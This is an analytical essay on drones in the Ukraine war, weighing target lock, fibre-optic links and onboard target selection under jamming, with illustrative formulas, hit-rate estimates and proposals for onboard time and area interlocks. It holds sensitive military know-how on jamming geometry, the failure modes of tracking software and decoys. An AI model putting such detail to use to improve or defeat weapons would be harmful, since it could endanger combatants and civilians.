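Defenders can concede nearly all of this about hurried approval and still keep the onboard interlocks. Defense One (2015) argued that testers can harden a system only against risks they know about, so some failures will always occur, and the greater challenge is to make systems fail safe. It proposed human "circuit breakers", modelled on the rules that halt share trading after a sudden plunge. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that war has no good equivalent, since nobody can call a timeout for both sides. An onboard time limit can at least be imposed without the enemy's agreement.

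Limits can also make the same imperfect software err less often. Let *p* be the share of objects in an area that are legitimate targets, *h* the chance that the software attacks a legitimate target it sees, and *f* the chance that it attacks anything else it sees. Then:

share of attacks that are wrong = (1 − *p*)*f* / [(1 − *p*)*f* + *ph*]

If *h* is 90 per cent and *f* is 5 per cent, again invented numbers, a third of the attacks are wrong on a road where one vehicle in ten is military. Inside a military depot where 95 per cent of the vehicles are legitimate targets, about 0.3 per cent are wrong. The share is lower because the crew has used what it knows about the place to keep the network away from objects it might mistake for targets, not because the network recognises anything better there.

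That benefit lasts only while the crew's knowledge of the place is right, so the area limit also needs a time limit, and both must be tight. Hehir mentions a US Navy test in which a drone escaped human control for three minutes and caused a tugboat to capsize, which a half-hour limit would not have prevented. In a city, an area limit may be useless because soldiers and civilians use the same streets. The third view is strongest there, and the defenders' best answer may be to forbid onboard target selection altogether.

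### Where the three views part

Critics and defenders disagree about how often the link fails before a person has marked a target. On the third view, how often it fails matters less, because a working link proves only that someone could have judged the target.

The three groups divide differently over decision time. Critics and the third group agree that it is sometimes close to zero, but critics would then lift the restrictions on the weapon, while the third group would restrict it. Defenders would rely on limits set in advance. The groups also assess an interlock's drawbacks differently. Critics count the good shots it blocks, defenders subtract the bad shots it blocks from that count, and the third group suspects that a consent interlock with no drawbacks is not doing anything.

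They also disagree about whether armed forces will keep the interlocks they have. Scharre says senior American officers strongly believe in keeping humans in the loop, although official policy does not require it. He expects strong competitive pressure to remove them from it in at least some situations. Bode and Watts describe a slower change in which each new automated function leaves the operator with less to decide. An army could keep every interlock through that process and still lose the judgement they were meant to secure.

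## Drones that finish an attack on a target a person chose

Small attack drones in Ukraine provide the most evidence on how much of the engagement decision people lose to jamming. Most are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers into the target by watching live video from the nose. An ordinary FPV drone that loses its link usually drops out of the sky, according to the drone news site DroneXL (2026). A drone with target lock keeps flying towards the object its pilot has marked.

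### Why the link fails near the target

A jammer drowns out the operator's commands at the drone's receiver, so the closer transmitter has a large advantage. In open air, radio power falls with the square of the distance. If the two transmitters are equally powerful, with the operator at distance *D* from the drone and the jammer at distance *d*, then:

jamming power / command power = (*D*/*d*)²

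If, for example, the operator is 10 kilometres away and the jammer is 250 metres away, the jamming is 1,600 times as strong as the commands. Radios have ways to resist, but the difference is large enough that a portable jammer beside a truck can break a link that has held for the whole flight. According to CSIS, Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, then commander of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, said that Ukraine's own jammers also frequently interfere with its drones.

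A drone also has to descend to hit something on the ground, which shortens the distance at which an antenna at ground level has a clear line to it. Over perfectly flat land, that distance is about 3.6√*h* kilometres for a drone at a height of *h* metres, which gives 36 kilometres at 100 metres and 8 kilometres at 5 metres. Hills, trees and buildings shorten it further. A satellite link isn't limited by the horizon, but a steep dive can break it, as happens with the Hornet.

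Even a working link can lag by two to three seconds, according to operators who spoke to CSIS. A truck moving at 80 kilometres per hour covers 44 to 67 metres in that time, so a pilot steering by hand is aiming at a place the truck has already left. Onboard guidance would therefore help even without jamming.

Jamming may also matter less than the critics assume, at least far behind the front. An officer of Ukraine's Azov corps, whose crews hunt supply trucks, roughly estimated in TWZ's *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines* that jamming makes up about 10 per cent of Russia's effort against drones. The rest includes nets, interceptor drones and men with shotguns, and a target lock can't defeat any of these. His figure is for effort, though, and the share of drones lost to jamming could be quite different.

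### From the operator's mark to impact

Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes a Ukrainian drone's video feed, which Russian forces reportedly intercepted. The signal drops out several times early on. At 56 seconds a menu appears, and the drone waits for its pilot to confirm a target. Six seconds later the on-screen message changes from "Aim" to "Attacking", and the drone flies at the marked point without further commands.

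Following a marked object is easier than recognising one. In video at 30 frames a second, a truck travelling at 80 kilometres per hour moves less than a metre between frames. So a simple tracker can take the patch of the image that the pilot marked, find the best match near the same place in the next frame, and repeat. The drone steers towards that patch. The Fourth Law's TFL-1 module also uses a neural network to refine the patch's outline.

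The drone carries the camera, the computer and the flight controls, so the attack continues when the link drops. By then a person has already decided to attack the target.

The most basic form of lock confines the software without any extra mechanism, because until someone marks an object there is nothing to follow.

People may choose the target even earlier than that. A surveillance drone spotted signs that an enemy drone team had moved into abandoned warehouses at Borysivka, a village on the Russian border. The Ukrainians sent two ordinary drones to hit the warehouses, but jammers stopped both. A pilot known as Lipa made the third attempt with a Bumblebee, a drone from a venture led by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, according to a New York Times report that the AI Incident Database reproduces. The Ukrainians had chosen the target before the first attempt, and they changed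 only the drone for the third.

Confinement weakens when makers add object recognition. A pilot in Ukraine's 58th brigade, call sign Mex, told Reuters that he can set an approximate waypoint several kilometres away and let the drone close in once its camera has captured the target. The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones*, which relays his account, adds that the onboard model has learned to recognise cars, trucks and motorcycles. This is still an attack on a target Mex chose if he has seen the vehicle beforehand, but the software chooses the vehicle if he has only picked a stretch of road.

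### What the hit rates are worth

In 2024 Ukrainian officials said that 30 to 50 per cent of FPV strikes hit their targets, or about 10 per cent for new pilots, and predicted about 80 per cent with AI. CSIS reports similar figures from its interviews: 10 to 15 per cent for most missions, 30 to 50 per cent for highly skilled pilots, and 70 to 80 per cent with autonomous navigation. It also reports that one or two drones can now do what used to take eight or nine, but this adds little because it follows from the hit rates. If each drone has a chance *p* of hitting, one hit takes 1/*p* drones on average, which is about eight at 12 per cent and 1.3 at 75 per cent.

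The gain depends heavily on the pilot's skill. Raising the hit rate from 15 to 75 per cent is a fivefold improvement, but a pilot who already hits half the time would get only 50 per cent more hits. Some of the benefit comes from replacing skill that new pilots lack, which helps an army short of trained people but has little to do with jamming.

Few counts from actual flights have been published, and those are small. RBC-Ukraine, relaying the French newspaper Le Monde in November 2025, reports that all of the first ten test launches with the TFL-1 module hit their targets, including some in places that radio signals did not reach. A pilot in the Nemesis brigade said that roughly half of the first 20 combat strikes succeeded. With so few strikes, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 27 to 73 per cent (a 95 per cent confidence interval). The module appears to do better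 than a novice pilot, but 20 strikes are too few to show that it does better than a skilled pilot flying without it.

Schmidt's drones reportedly do better. DroneXL (2026), summarising the New York Times investigation in January, gives them an "autonomous hit rate" of over 70 per cent. Such a rate depends on which flights people count. Let *q* be the share of launched drones that get close enough for the pilot to lock on, and *k* the share of locks that end in a hit. Then:

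hits per launch = *q* × *k*

Suppose six drones in ten get close enough, a figure invented for illustration. If 70 per cent of the locks succeed, 42 per cent of launches end in a hit. Lock improves *k*, but it does not help drones that are shot down before they can use it.

The makers' claims are larger and harder to check. The Fourth Law and its partner Ukrainian Armor say the TFL-1 makes strikes two to four times as effective, according to Censor.NET's *8-inch UB60D FPV drone with autonomous terminal guidance system codified*. The Fourth Law makes the same claim for the Kolibri 10 Advance, a larger drone it built with TAF Industries. These figures are the manufacturers' own estimates, with no details of how they were tested, according to the Ukrainian news site 24 Канал's *Український FPV-дрон з ШІ навчився атакувати навіть після втрати зв'язку* ("Ukrainian FPV drone with AI has learned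 to attack even after losing its link"). A fourfold gain is impossible for a pilot who already hits more than 25 per cent of the time, so the top of the range can apply only to weak pilots or very heavy jamming.

Colonel Ruslan Shevchuk, who commands the 58th brigade, called the module "truly effective" in Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian developer of AI systems for FPV drones attracts funding* (2025), though he gave no hit rate. He said its abilities were clearest on "special missions". If crews save the module for unusual targets, comparing those flights with ordinary ones could make it look better or worse than it is.

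Comparing this year's hit rate with last year's would not work either, because a module could be helping a great deal while the overall rate still drops. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* reports that Max Makarchuk, head of AI at Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology accelerator, said the share of drones hitting their targets keeps falling.

A fair test would send the same pilots against the same kinds of target in the same weeks, with working modules assigned to drones at random. Someone other than the maker would count the hits and include every launch, even those that ended before the pilot found a target. By the usual statistical standards, distinguishing a true hit rate of 60 per cent from one of 30 per cent takes just over 40 flights in each group. The Nemesis brigade bought 100 modules, so one brigade could nearly run this test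 by itself.

### How far lock has spread

Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War in Washington judged that neither side was yet using AI drones at scale, according to Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI*. According to Інше ТВ's *Українські FPV-дрони отримали ШІ-наведення* (2025) ("Ukrainian FPV drones get AI guidance"), about 20 brigades were using the TFL-1 by that November, and it added no more than a tenth to the price of a typical FPV drone.

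In December 2026 The Fourth Law merged with the camera maker Odd Systems. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Companies The Fourth Law and Odd Systems Join Forces* (2026) reports that more than 70 Ukrainian units use the companies' autonomy systems, and that hundreds of thousands of drones carry their cameras or modules. The number of drones with target lock is unclear, because a camera alone doesn't provide it. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, founder of The Fourth Law, had expected most front-line drones to have target lock by about the middle of 2026, according to Ukraine's Arms Monitor. Ukraine builds millions of FPV drones a year, so the new figures do not establish that he was right. He also says that a shortage of optical fibre for cable-guided drones, which can't be jammed, is pushing units towards autonomy.

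*Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) reports that lock reached short-range drones in 2025 and "middle-strike" drones, which attack supply routes well behind the front, in 2026. The Hornet is a middle-strike drone. By May 2026 there were enough of them over Russian supply roads that they sometimes crossed paths, according to *So many Ukrainian AI drones are hunting Russian trucks* (Euromaidan Press, 2026).

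*American Hornet* (Shumlianskyi, 2026) describes a drone whose software labels the objects it detects on the operator's screen, as well as tracking a chosen target. The operator decides which object to attack, and the drone locks on from about 300 to 500 metres. Shumlianskyi's account draws partly on Russian examinations of wreckage because the manufacturer publishes almost nothing.

Accounts differ on how much the Hornet needs its operator. George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War says it can select a truck by itself without a connection, according to Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*. The Azov officer told TWZ that the whole process can run without a person, but that his unit's policy reserves the decision for the operator. The two statements are compatible if Barros is describing what the drone can do and the officer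 is describing how his crews use it. In that case, a rule keeps the decision with the operator, and the officer mentioned no mechanism that would stop a crew from ignoring it.

Target lock has also spread to defensive drones such as the LITAVR, an interceptor that the Ukrainian company F-Drones makes to destroy Russian attack drones. Its system highlights a target at up to 2 kilometres. The drone steers itself once the pilot has confirmed the target by eye and pressed a button marked "Intercept". The pilot still controls the thrust and can detonate the drone remotely, according to Censor.NET's *Defender Media shows video of how terminal guidance system works*. F-Drones has installed the system on every LITAVR since March 2026 without raising the price.

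### When the lock fails

Crews who tried the early systems were often disappointed. In 2024, sellers of cheap do-it-yourself kits entered the market and offered no training. Viktor Sakharchuk, who runs the Ukrainian firm Twist Robotics, told Euromaidan Press that the kits worked badly and that soldiers lost interest within about three months. He sells a competing product, but pilots in the same article describe similar problems. One from the 110th brigade called AI targeting "raw, unfinished tech" that performed badly against vehicles on rough ground.

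That seems to contradict the makers' claim that the TFL-1 can follow a vehicle at 80 kilometres per hour. The test conditions may explain the difference. Soldiers told Euromaidan Press that the systems work best on flat, open ground and struggle in hills and forests. A truck on a clear road stays in view, but a truck driving behind trees keeps disappearing, and the system may then match something else in the next frame.

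Heorhii Volkov, who commands a drone unit in the Khartiia brigade, said that trees confuse the software and that it can mistake a puddle with a metallic shine for a vehicle. In one attack on a concealed vehicle, his crew switched the AI on only after the first hit. He finds such systems most useful when the target is already burning and easy to see, which severely limits a weapon meant to find hidden targets.

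Some of these problems have partial solutions. A night version of The Fourth Law's drone carries a thermal camera and can lock on from 50 to 800 metres, according to 24 Канал. Photographs in TWZ show Russian trucks painted in white stripes and swirls, apparently to confuse the recognition software. The paint may be less effective against a plain tracker, because a bold pattern could be easy to follow once a person has marked it.

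The most worrying failure would be a lock that moves from the chosen target to something else. Shumlianskyi reports cases in which a Hornet changed its target and attacked infantry, and suggests that soldiers may be on its list of priority targets. The operator might also have redirected the drone, or the lock might have slipped from a vehicle to the men beside it. Unless the operator redirected the drone, nobody approved the attack on the infantry. Video of the flights might show which of these happened, but it can't be determined from wreckage.

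Other failures only waste the drone. The Hornet has missed because its automatic dive did not allow for small obstacles. A drone using lock also tends to hit a vehicle away from its weakest point, so a tank may survive.

### An approval nobody can withdraw

If a civilian car pulls up beside the target, the pilot can steer away while the link works, but nobody can call off the attack once the link fails. The time between losing the link and impact depends on how far away the pilot locked on and how fast the drone flies. The figures below combine the lock distances and top speeds that 24 Канал, Shumlianskyi and Censor.NET report, and assume that the link fails immediately after the lock and the target stands still.

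| Drone | Lock distance | Top speed | Shortest time to impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lupynis-10 (night FPV drone with TFL-1) | 50–800 m | 120 km/h | 1.5–24 seconds |
| Hornet | 300–500 m | 200 km/h in a dive | 5–9 seconds |
| LITAVR | up to 2 km | 300 km/h | up to 24 seconds |

A person on foot covers about 7 metres in five seconds, and a car at 50 kilometres per hour covers about 70. In 24 seconds the car covers more than 300 metres, so a vehicle that was nowhere near the truck when the pilot approved the attack could be next to it at impact. Locking on from farther away helps against more powerful jammers but leaves more time for the situation to change after the pilot approves the attack. The Kolibri can lock on from a kilometre away.

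Soldiers already approve attacks that nobody can call off. A mortar crew cannot recall a bomb that will be in the air for twenty seconds, and the crew may never have seen the target, whereas the drone's pilot was looking at it on live video. By that comparison, a short lock is one of the better-informed ways to attack. An ordinary FPV drone gives its pilot more control, because the pilot can turn it away at the last moment, but only while the link holds. Under jamming, the pilot loses control and the drone comes down wherever it happens to be, with its explosives on board.

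Relying on the software to notice a civilian would be unwise, because a tracker that follows a truck perfectly may have no information about the bus beside it. According to Інше ТВ, an engineer in the Nemesis brigade told Le Monde that the module would need more powerful cameras to recognise people reliably. Oleksii Hetman, a Ukrainian military analyst, told UNN that such software compares images with stored examples but does not understand the situation as an operator does.

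A time limit would be more dependable. For example, an onboard interlock could break off any attack that continued for more than ten seconds without contact from the pilot. At 120 kilometres per hour, the drone covers about 330 metres in that time, just enough to cross the 200 to 300 metres that portable jammers protect. The limit would therefore reduce the drone's effectiveness only slightly against those jammers, but much more against powerful ones with a longer range. A civilian who arrived within the ten seconds would still be at risk.

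The drone would then need a safe way to dispose of its warhead. Shumlianskyi reports that the Hornet has a programmable self-destruct mode, which might be safe over an empty field but not over a crowded street. The Latvian Blaze interceptor destroys itself as soon as its link breaks, so its maker has in effect set the limit at zero.

The ten-second limit that suits a target on a road would probably be a mistake for the LITAVR, which attacks Russian attack drones in the air. Few civilians are likely to come between it and its target, though a friendly aircraft might, and breaking off the attack could let the Russian drone reach a city.

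### What jamming moved on board first

As the critics predicted, jamming has pushed autonomy onto the drone on both sides. But the autonomy both armies have been buying in quantity guides the drone to a target that a person chose. According to the Institute for the Study of War, Russian developers announced serial production of the Tyuvik attack drone in May 2025 and describe it as striking by itself after an operator has determined the target. Ukrainian units pay for a neural network that makes no engagement decision, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that machine learning is worthless unless it makes that decision.

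The fact that armies adopted this arrangement first does not prove that it is enough, because they may have simply started with the easy part. Bohdan Sas, co-founder of the Ukrainian drone company Buntar Aerospace, told Business Insider that locking on and guiding the last stretch are "relatively easy" to automate, according to UNIAN. Censor.NET reports that many manufacturers treat terminal guidance as a stage on the way to full autonomy. The Fourth Law has a five-step plan for getting there.

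Target lock also partly answers people who doubt that hurried approval involves any judgement. The pilot has looked at a particular object seconds before the attack, whereas a commander may approve only an area on a map. However, the pilot may not be able to tell a military van from a civilian one on a poor analogue picture. Hit rates do not measure this, because a drone that strikes the wrong van where its pilot aimed still counts as a hit.

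The defenders' case is weakest when the link fails early. A pilot must fly the drone by hand to within sight of a target before marking it. If jamming cuts the link before then, the mission may fail, as Euromaidan Press points out, however good the target lock is.

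## When jamming cuts the link before a person can choose a target

The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) cites the head of a Ukrainian drone company, who complained in 2024 that Russia had put its jammers along the front line instead of beside the targets, which made it hard to stay connected to a drone after launch. It also cites another manufacturer, who said in May 2025 that crews struggled to get quadcopters close enough to a target for machine vision to work.

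Target lock doesn't help a pilot who loses the video before choosing a target, and the critics conclude that the drone must then choose for itself. But an army can also try to keep the link working by other means, or send the drone along a planned route to a target whose position the army already knows. A person still chooses the target in both cases, though neither method works everywhere.

### Keeping the pilot connected

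A fibre-optic drone unwinds a glass fibre as it flies. Commands and video travel through the fibre, so they cannot be jammed. Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study based on 38 interviews, dates the first documented use to March 2024, when the radio specialist Serhii Beskrestnov identified Russian drones using fibre. Ukraine copied them about a week later. In January 2026 such drones typically had a range of 15 to 25 kilometres, but more recent reports put it at 40 to 50 kilometres, and up to 65 for Russian drones.

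Fibre-optic cable used to be too expensive. When one Ukrainian company built a fibre-optic drone in 2022, 500 metres of cable cost $1,000, so the cable for a 20-kilometre flight would have cost $40,000. Manufacturers began producing the cable in large quantities only in 2024 and 2025.

The drone also has to carry the heavy, bulky spool, so it can carry less explosive and is less agile. Trees snag the cable, and in the woods of Russia's Kursk region the drones had to fly so slowly that Ukrainian soldiers shot them down with shotguns. But a cable also works in basements and tunnels, where radio-controlled drones lose their signal.

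Vitaliy Goncharuk, former chair of Ukraine's artificial intelligence committee, told Euromaidan Press in 2025 that fibre-optic links had turned out "far more effective than AI-based targeting". Target lock has since become much more common, so his comparison may be out of date.

A few drones with fibre-optic cables can also help drones that use radio. A participant in Molloy's study described sending one FPV drone ahead to find and destroy the jamming station before the others follow. If the first drone is controlled by cable, the rest can use ordinary radio and their pilots can still choose the targets.

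The Hornet mostly attacks targets beyond the reach of a cable. Journalists from France 24 examined 13 videos of drone strikes and found that nine took place more than 80 kilometres behind the front, according to Modern Ghana. The Hornet's satellite terminal works at that distance, but Russia is trying to jam satellite links too. Ukrainian forces have struck a Russian station for jamming Starlink in the Donetsk region, according to UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories*.

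A second drone can hover at altitude and relay the signal, which helps it reach past the horizon and reduces the jammer's advantage. Against a jammer of equal power 250 metres from the drone, replacing an operator 10 kilometres away with a relay at 2 kilometres cuts that advantage from 1,600 times to 64. A radio that resists jamming may be able to overcome the remaining advantage, but the relay has to fly closer to the enemy and can be an easy target.

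Crews also change frequencies. Molloy reports that FPV drones mostly used two bands in 2023, at 868 and 915 megahertz, and that by 2025 they used frequencies from 300–400 up to 1,200 megahertz. A jammer that spreads the same power over ten times as much spectrum puts a tenth as much on each frequency. Molloy finds that jammers along the front do not cover the full range. The gaps move as each side adapts, so a link that works one month may fail the next.

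Some drones carry Ukrainian SIM cards and use the commercial mobile network. Ukraine could stop any Russian drones doing this over its cities by switching off the network, but that would also cut off its own population.

An army might also remove a drone's radio link to avoid detection, even where the link would have worked. Mediafax's *Rușii folosesc drone complet autonome, invizibile pentru detectoare și interferențele electromagnetice* points out that most Ukrainian drone detectors look for control signals, so they miss a drone that receives none. Control by fibre-optic cable also avoids radio signals and keeps the pilot involved, as long as the target is within range.

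### Following a route to a known target

When a drone flies to coordinates, people have already chosen the target. The software only has to navigate there and does not have to recognise anything on arrival. This is easy to confuse with onboard target selection, because in both cases the drone attacks without a pilot, and reports often call both "AI".

Operation Spiderweb, the June 2025 attack on Russian air bases by Ukraine's security service, the SBU, shows how the confusion arises. CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare* counts more than 40 aircraft destroyed or damaged at four bases. According to Firstpost's *Ukraine releases new footage of daring AI drone strikes*, the SBU said its control technology combined "autonomous artificial intelligence algorithms and manual operator intervention". Drones that lost their signal kept to a planned route, and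 their warheads activated when they reached "a specifically designated target".

The words "specifically designated" matter because the targets had apparently been assigned in advance. Vasyl Malyuk, then head of the SBU, said every pilot had been given a particular aircraft and a terrain model showing the route to it, according to Interfax-Ukraine. Ukrinform's *Source* cites an SBU source who described real-time remote control from thousands of kilometres away. The defence publisher Janes saw waypoint flight in an image of the control software and thought pilots had probably steered by hand near the targets. Lyuba Shipovich, who runs the Ukrainian organisation Dignitas, told Euromaidan Press that the AI stabilised the drones and "isn't making decisions about targets".

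On these accounts, Spiderweb is evidence that a drone that loses its link can finish its mission without choosing a target itself. However, the SBU said only that "some" drones lost their signal, and the software may have used the drones' cameras to correct the final approach to an aircraft.

This method suits a bomber on an airfield, which usually stays where it is, but not a moving truck. A drone flying at 120 kilometres per hour needs ten minutes to cover 20 kilometres. In that time a truck at 60 kilometres per hour can move 10 kilometres, so coordinates from before the launch would be useless.

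A planned route can still help against trucks if the jamming forms a belt along the front. The drone could cross the belt by itself and reconnect on the other side through a satellite or a relay. The pilot could then look for a truck and mark it. The software would fly part of the route, but the pilot would still decide whether to attack.

### Drones that reportedly chose for themselves

The best-documented case of onboard selection is the Russian Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing attack drone. On 6 July 2026, one flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine. It failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, killing a 19-year-old student and two men, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*.

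The account comes from a New York Times investigation based on interviews with Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators. They believe that people programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station and that its software then picked the final target there, probably propane tanks. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) sets out their evidence. The drones, a group of about six, had cameras but no antennas and emitted no radio signals. Each contained a small unencrypted computer, an Nvidia Jetson Orin, so investigators could examine its stored terrain images and code. They said the code showed which kinds of object the drone would recognise and attack.

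Of this evidence, only the code can show that the software chose a target, and the public description of the code comes from the Ukrainian side. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers were its own, but the same computer could be running a navigation program or a target lock. The missing antenna rules out a pilot steering in the last seconds, but a drone flying to fixed coordinates doesn't need an antenna either. The wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians does not appear in the article, and the computers that reporters photographed came from two other drones.

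It is also uncertain how much the drone chose. If its crew picked the petrol station and the software picked a tank inside it, the software did something closer to aiming than to choosing a target. Vadim Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, described it as a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to pursue certain objects, according to Digi24's *În câțiva ani, vom trăi ca în filmul Terminatorul* ("In a few years we will live as in the film Terminator"). But International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* reports that the crew sent the drone only to the general vicinity. Antena 3's *Minicomputere fabricate de Nvidia alimentează dronele cu inteligență artificială ale Moscovei* says the software had learned a range of possible targets, including petrol stations. A drone that would attack any of these along its way would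 be choosing in the full sense.

The three deaths are little evidence of how well the software recognises things, because the weapon apparently never reached the object the software had picked. A pilot with live video might have steered around the building, or might have hit the propane tanks and killed more people. Either way, people decided to attack a petrol station in a city.

It is hard to tell how many of these drones Russia is flying. Digi24 reports that Russia has used the autonomous Molniya widely around Zaporizhzhia, but also that, according to Beskrestnov, both sides are in the early stages of testing such systems in combat. Both reports could be true if Russia is running a large trial.

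Russia's V2U has probably flown far more sorties, but there is less public evidence of their results. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War reported that Russia was launching 30 to 50 self-targeting drones a day, probably V2Us, in groups of two to six. At that rate, Russia would have flown 900 to 1,500 sorties in a month. The report includes no count of what the drones hit.

An operator may have been able to watch or intervene on some V2U flights. Euromaidan Press reported that drones of the same description carried a 4G modem, and Ukrainian intelligence found a wireless adapter in the V2U, according to International Business Times. Beskrestnov thinks that Russia uses the V2U to train its neural network, which would be a good reason to send video back. He also said he had seen the antenna-free design on a V2U before he saw it on a Molniya, so there may be several versions of the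 V2U.

Tom's Hardware reports that Ukraine's own tests in occupied Crimea targeted fuel storage and military equipment, and that Ukrainian quadcopters killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024. The evidence on the Hornet still concerns what it can do without a link, and its manufacturer declined to comment to France 24 on how it is piloted.

### Decoys and other wrong targets

Footage from January 2024 shows a Lancet, a Russian loitering munition, locking on to an armoured vehicle and then swerving at the last moment into a pile of debris. That Lancet had at least started with the right target. A drone that searches by itself can also choose the wrong target from the start, and both armies have put effort into providing decoys.

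Pavlo Narozhnyi's charity gives Ukrainian troops dummy M777 howitzers. He says a dummy costs $500 and draws an average of three or four Lancets, which cost $35,000 to $40,000 each, according to UNIAN's *ВСУ уничтожили вражеский Су-34 с помощью макета-приманки системы Patriot*. On his figures, a dummy uses up at least $105,000 worth of munitions on average. He has an interest in their success, but the trade would still be good if he were exaggerating tenfold.

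Decoys fool people as well. Narozhnyi says it is practically impossible to tell from the air whether a howitzer is real. UNIAN reported that Russian troops were already setting out mannequins in 2024, probably to mislead the human pilots of FPV drones. The Ukrainian outlet Focus, citing the BBC, reported that more than half of some kinds of weapon deployed in Ukraine are dummies. If half the howitzers in an area are plywood and nobody can tell the difference, half the attacks on howitzers will be wasted whether a person or a neural network chooses the targets.

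Without a link, the mistake is harder to correct. A pilot who sees on video that the target is plywood can warn the next crew, but a drone without a link sends nothing back. Unless a separate surveillance drone is watching, a whole batch with the same software could attack the same dummy one after another.

Decoys and disguises may work better against software than against people. According to the researcher Brady Africk, cited by the Ukrainian outlet Telegraf, Russia paints aircraft silhouettes on its airfields that could deceive a drone with an ordinary camera but not one that attacks by coordinates. In Zaporizhzhia, defenders have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. Russian troops have put uniformed mannequins with mock machine guns in pickup trucks beside the supply roads, probably to distract Hornets, though UNN says there is no reliable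 data on whether this works.

An attacker fooled by a dummy howitzer loses a drone. Sheeting around a propane tank could have a worse result, because a drone that fails to find the tank may strike something else nearby that looks enough like it.

### One hundred sorties

To compare the options using invented numbers, suppose that an army flies 100 sorties against targets whose positions it does not know in advance. In 80 sorties, the link lasts long enough for the pilot to mark a target, and in 40 of those it lasts until impact. Pilots hit 80 per cent of the time when they keep the link. When the link fails after marking, target lock hits 70 per cent of the time. When it fails before marking, onboard selection hits a correct target half the time.

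Without any autonomy, the army gets 40 × 0.8 = 32 hits. Target lock adds 28 hits from the 40 sorties that lose the link after a person marks the target. Onboard selection can help only in the remaining 20 sorties, where it adds 10 hits.

Suppose the jamming starts much earlier, so that pilots mark a target in only 30 sorties and keep the link until impact in 15.

| | Jamming near the target | Jamming at the front line |
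|---|---|---|
| Sorties in which the pilot marks a target | 80 | 30 |
| Sorties with a link until impact | 40 | 15 |
| Hits by pilots alone | 32 | 12 |
| Hits with target lock added | 60 | 22.5 |
| Hits with onboard selection added as well | 70 | 57.5 |

The software is equally good in both columns, but an army that forbids onboard selection loses a seventh of its hits in the first and three-fifths in the second. The critics are therefore right about the second column but mostly wrong about the first.

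With *M* for the sorties in which the pilot marks a target and *I* for those with a link until impact, the general formula is:

hits = 0.8*I* + 0.7(*M* − *I*) + 0.5(100 − *M*)

In both columns, *I* is half of *M*. If that ratio holds, onboard selection adds more hits than target lock once *M* drops below about 59.

The 50 per cent figure for onboard selection matters most and has the least evidence behind it. If the true figure were 10 per cent, because of decoys, trees and burnt-out wrecks, selection would add 7 hits in the second column instead of 35. At 50 per cent, if one in five failed selections hit something it should not have attacked, there would be 2 wrong engagements in the first column and 7 in the second. Heavier jamming therefore makes onboard selection more tempting but no safer, since both columns have one wrong engagement for every five extra hits.

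The second column also assumes the army has no other way to stay connected. If fibre-optic drones kept their link until impact in 70 sorties and the rest failed because of trees and broken cable, pilots would get 56 hits, almost as many as the 57.5 with onboard selection. The jamming might instead cover only a belt of ground, with half of the 70 drones that lose their link reconnecting behind it in time for a pilot to mark a target. Even if all 35 then lost the link again, target lock would add 24.5 hits, for a total of 47. Onboard selection would add another 17.5, half of what it adds without reconnection.

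### What an interlock can check without a link

On some sorties, the drone will still be out of reach of a cable and unable to send a signal back. If it is allowed to choose a target on those sorties, only onboard interlocks can restrict it.

A clock is the most dependable way to confine a drone, and it limits distance as well as time. One that flies at no more than 120 kilometres per hour, and may attack only in the first ten minutes after launch, cannot hit anything more than 20 kilometres from its launch point in still air. A tailwind of 36 kilometres per hour would stretch that to 26. This gives a crude outer boundary without any navigation, but the boundary also encloses the army's own trenches. An arming delay protects the launch crew, but a drone that has turned around by mistake could still be over friendly troops when the delay runs out.

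When satellite navigation is jammed, the simplest way for a drone to keep track of a tighter area limit is to calculate its position from speed, heading and time. An unmeasured crosswind of 5 metres per second would push it 3 kilometres off course in ten minutes, which is too far to enforce a one-kilometre box. Matching camera images to stored terrain data, as the V2U and the Molniya reportedly do, can correct the drift, but it may bring a machine-learned component back into the interlock.

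Limits on when and where a drone may strike cannot establish whether a howitzer is plywood, whether a truck is carrying shells or bread, or who is standing next to it. An area limit that included the Zaporizhzhia petrol station would have allowed the attack there. Once the link is cut, nobody can call the drone back, and the time between the last instruction and the strike is much longer than with target lock. A drone that loses its link 20 kilometres from its target area may fly for ten minutes on an old instruction, and in that time friendly troops can advance or a bus can stop at a checkpoint.

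The crew's knowledge of the place has to make up for all this, and crews know fixed military sites best. Shipovich says AI-enabled targeting works best at 40 to 120 kilometres, against fixed, valuable targets such as radars and jamming stations, where there is also less risk of hitting friendly troops. But a drone can often reach a fixed site by following a route, so the sites where the limits are most reliable are also those that least require onboard selection. An exception might be a missile launcher that moves around inside a large military base.

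Machine target selection would help most against moving trucks, where the limits on it are weakest. Since May 2026, Ukraine has stepped up its attacks on Russian supplies along the R-280 highway. The road runs through Mariupol, Berdiansk and Melitopol, so if the weapon is confined to an area that includes the convoys, that area probably includes civilian traffic too.

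## Guns and missiles that must fire within seconds

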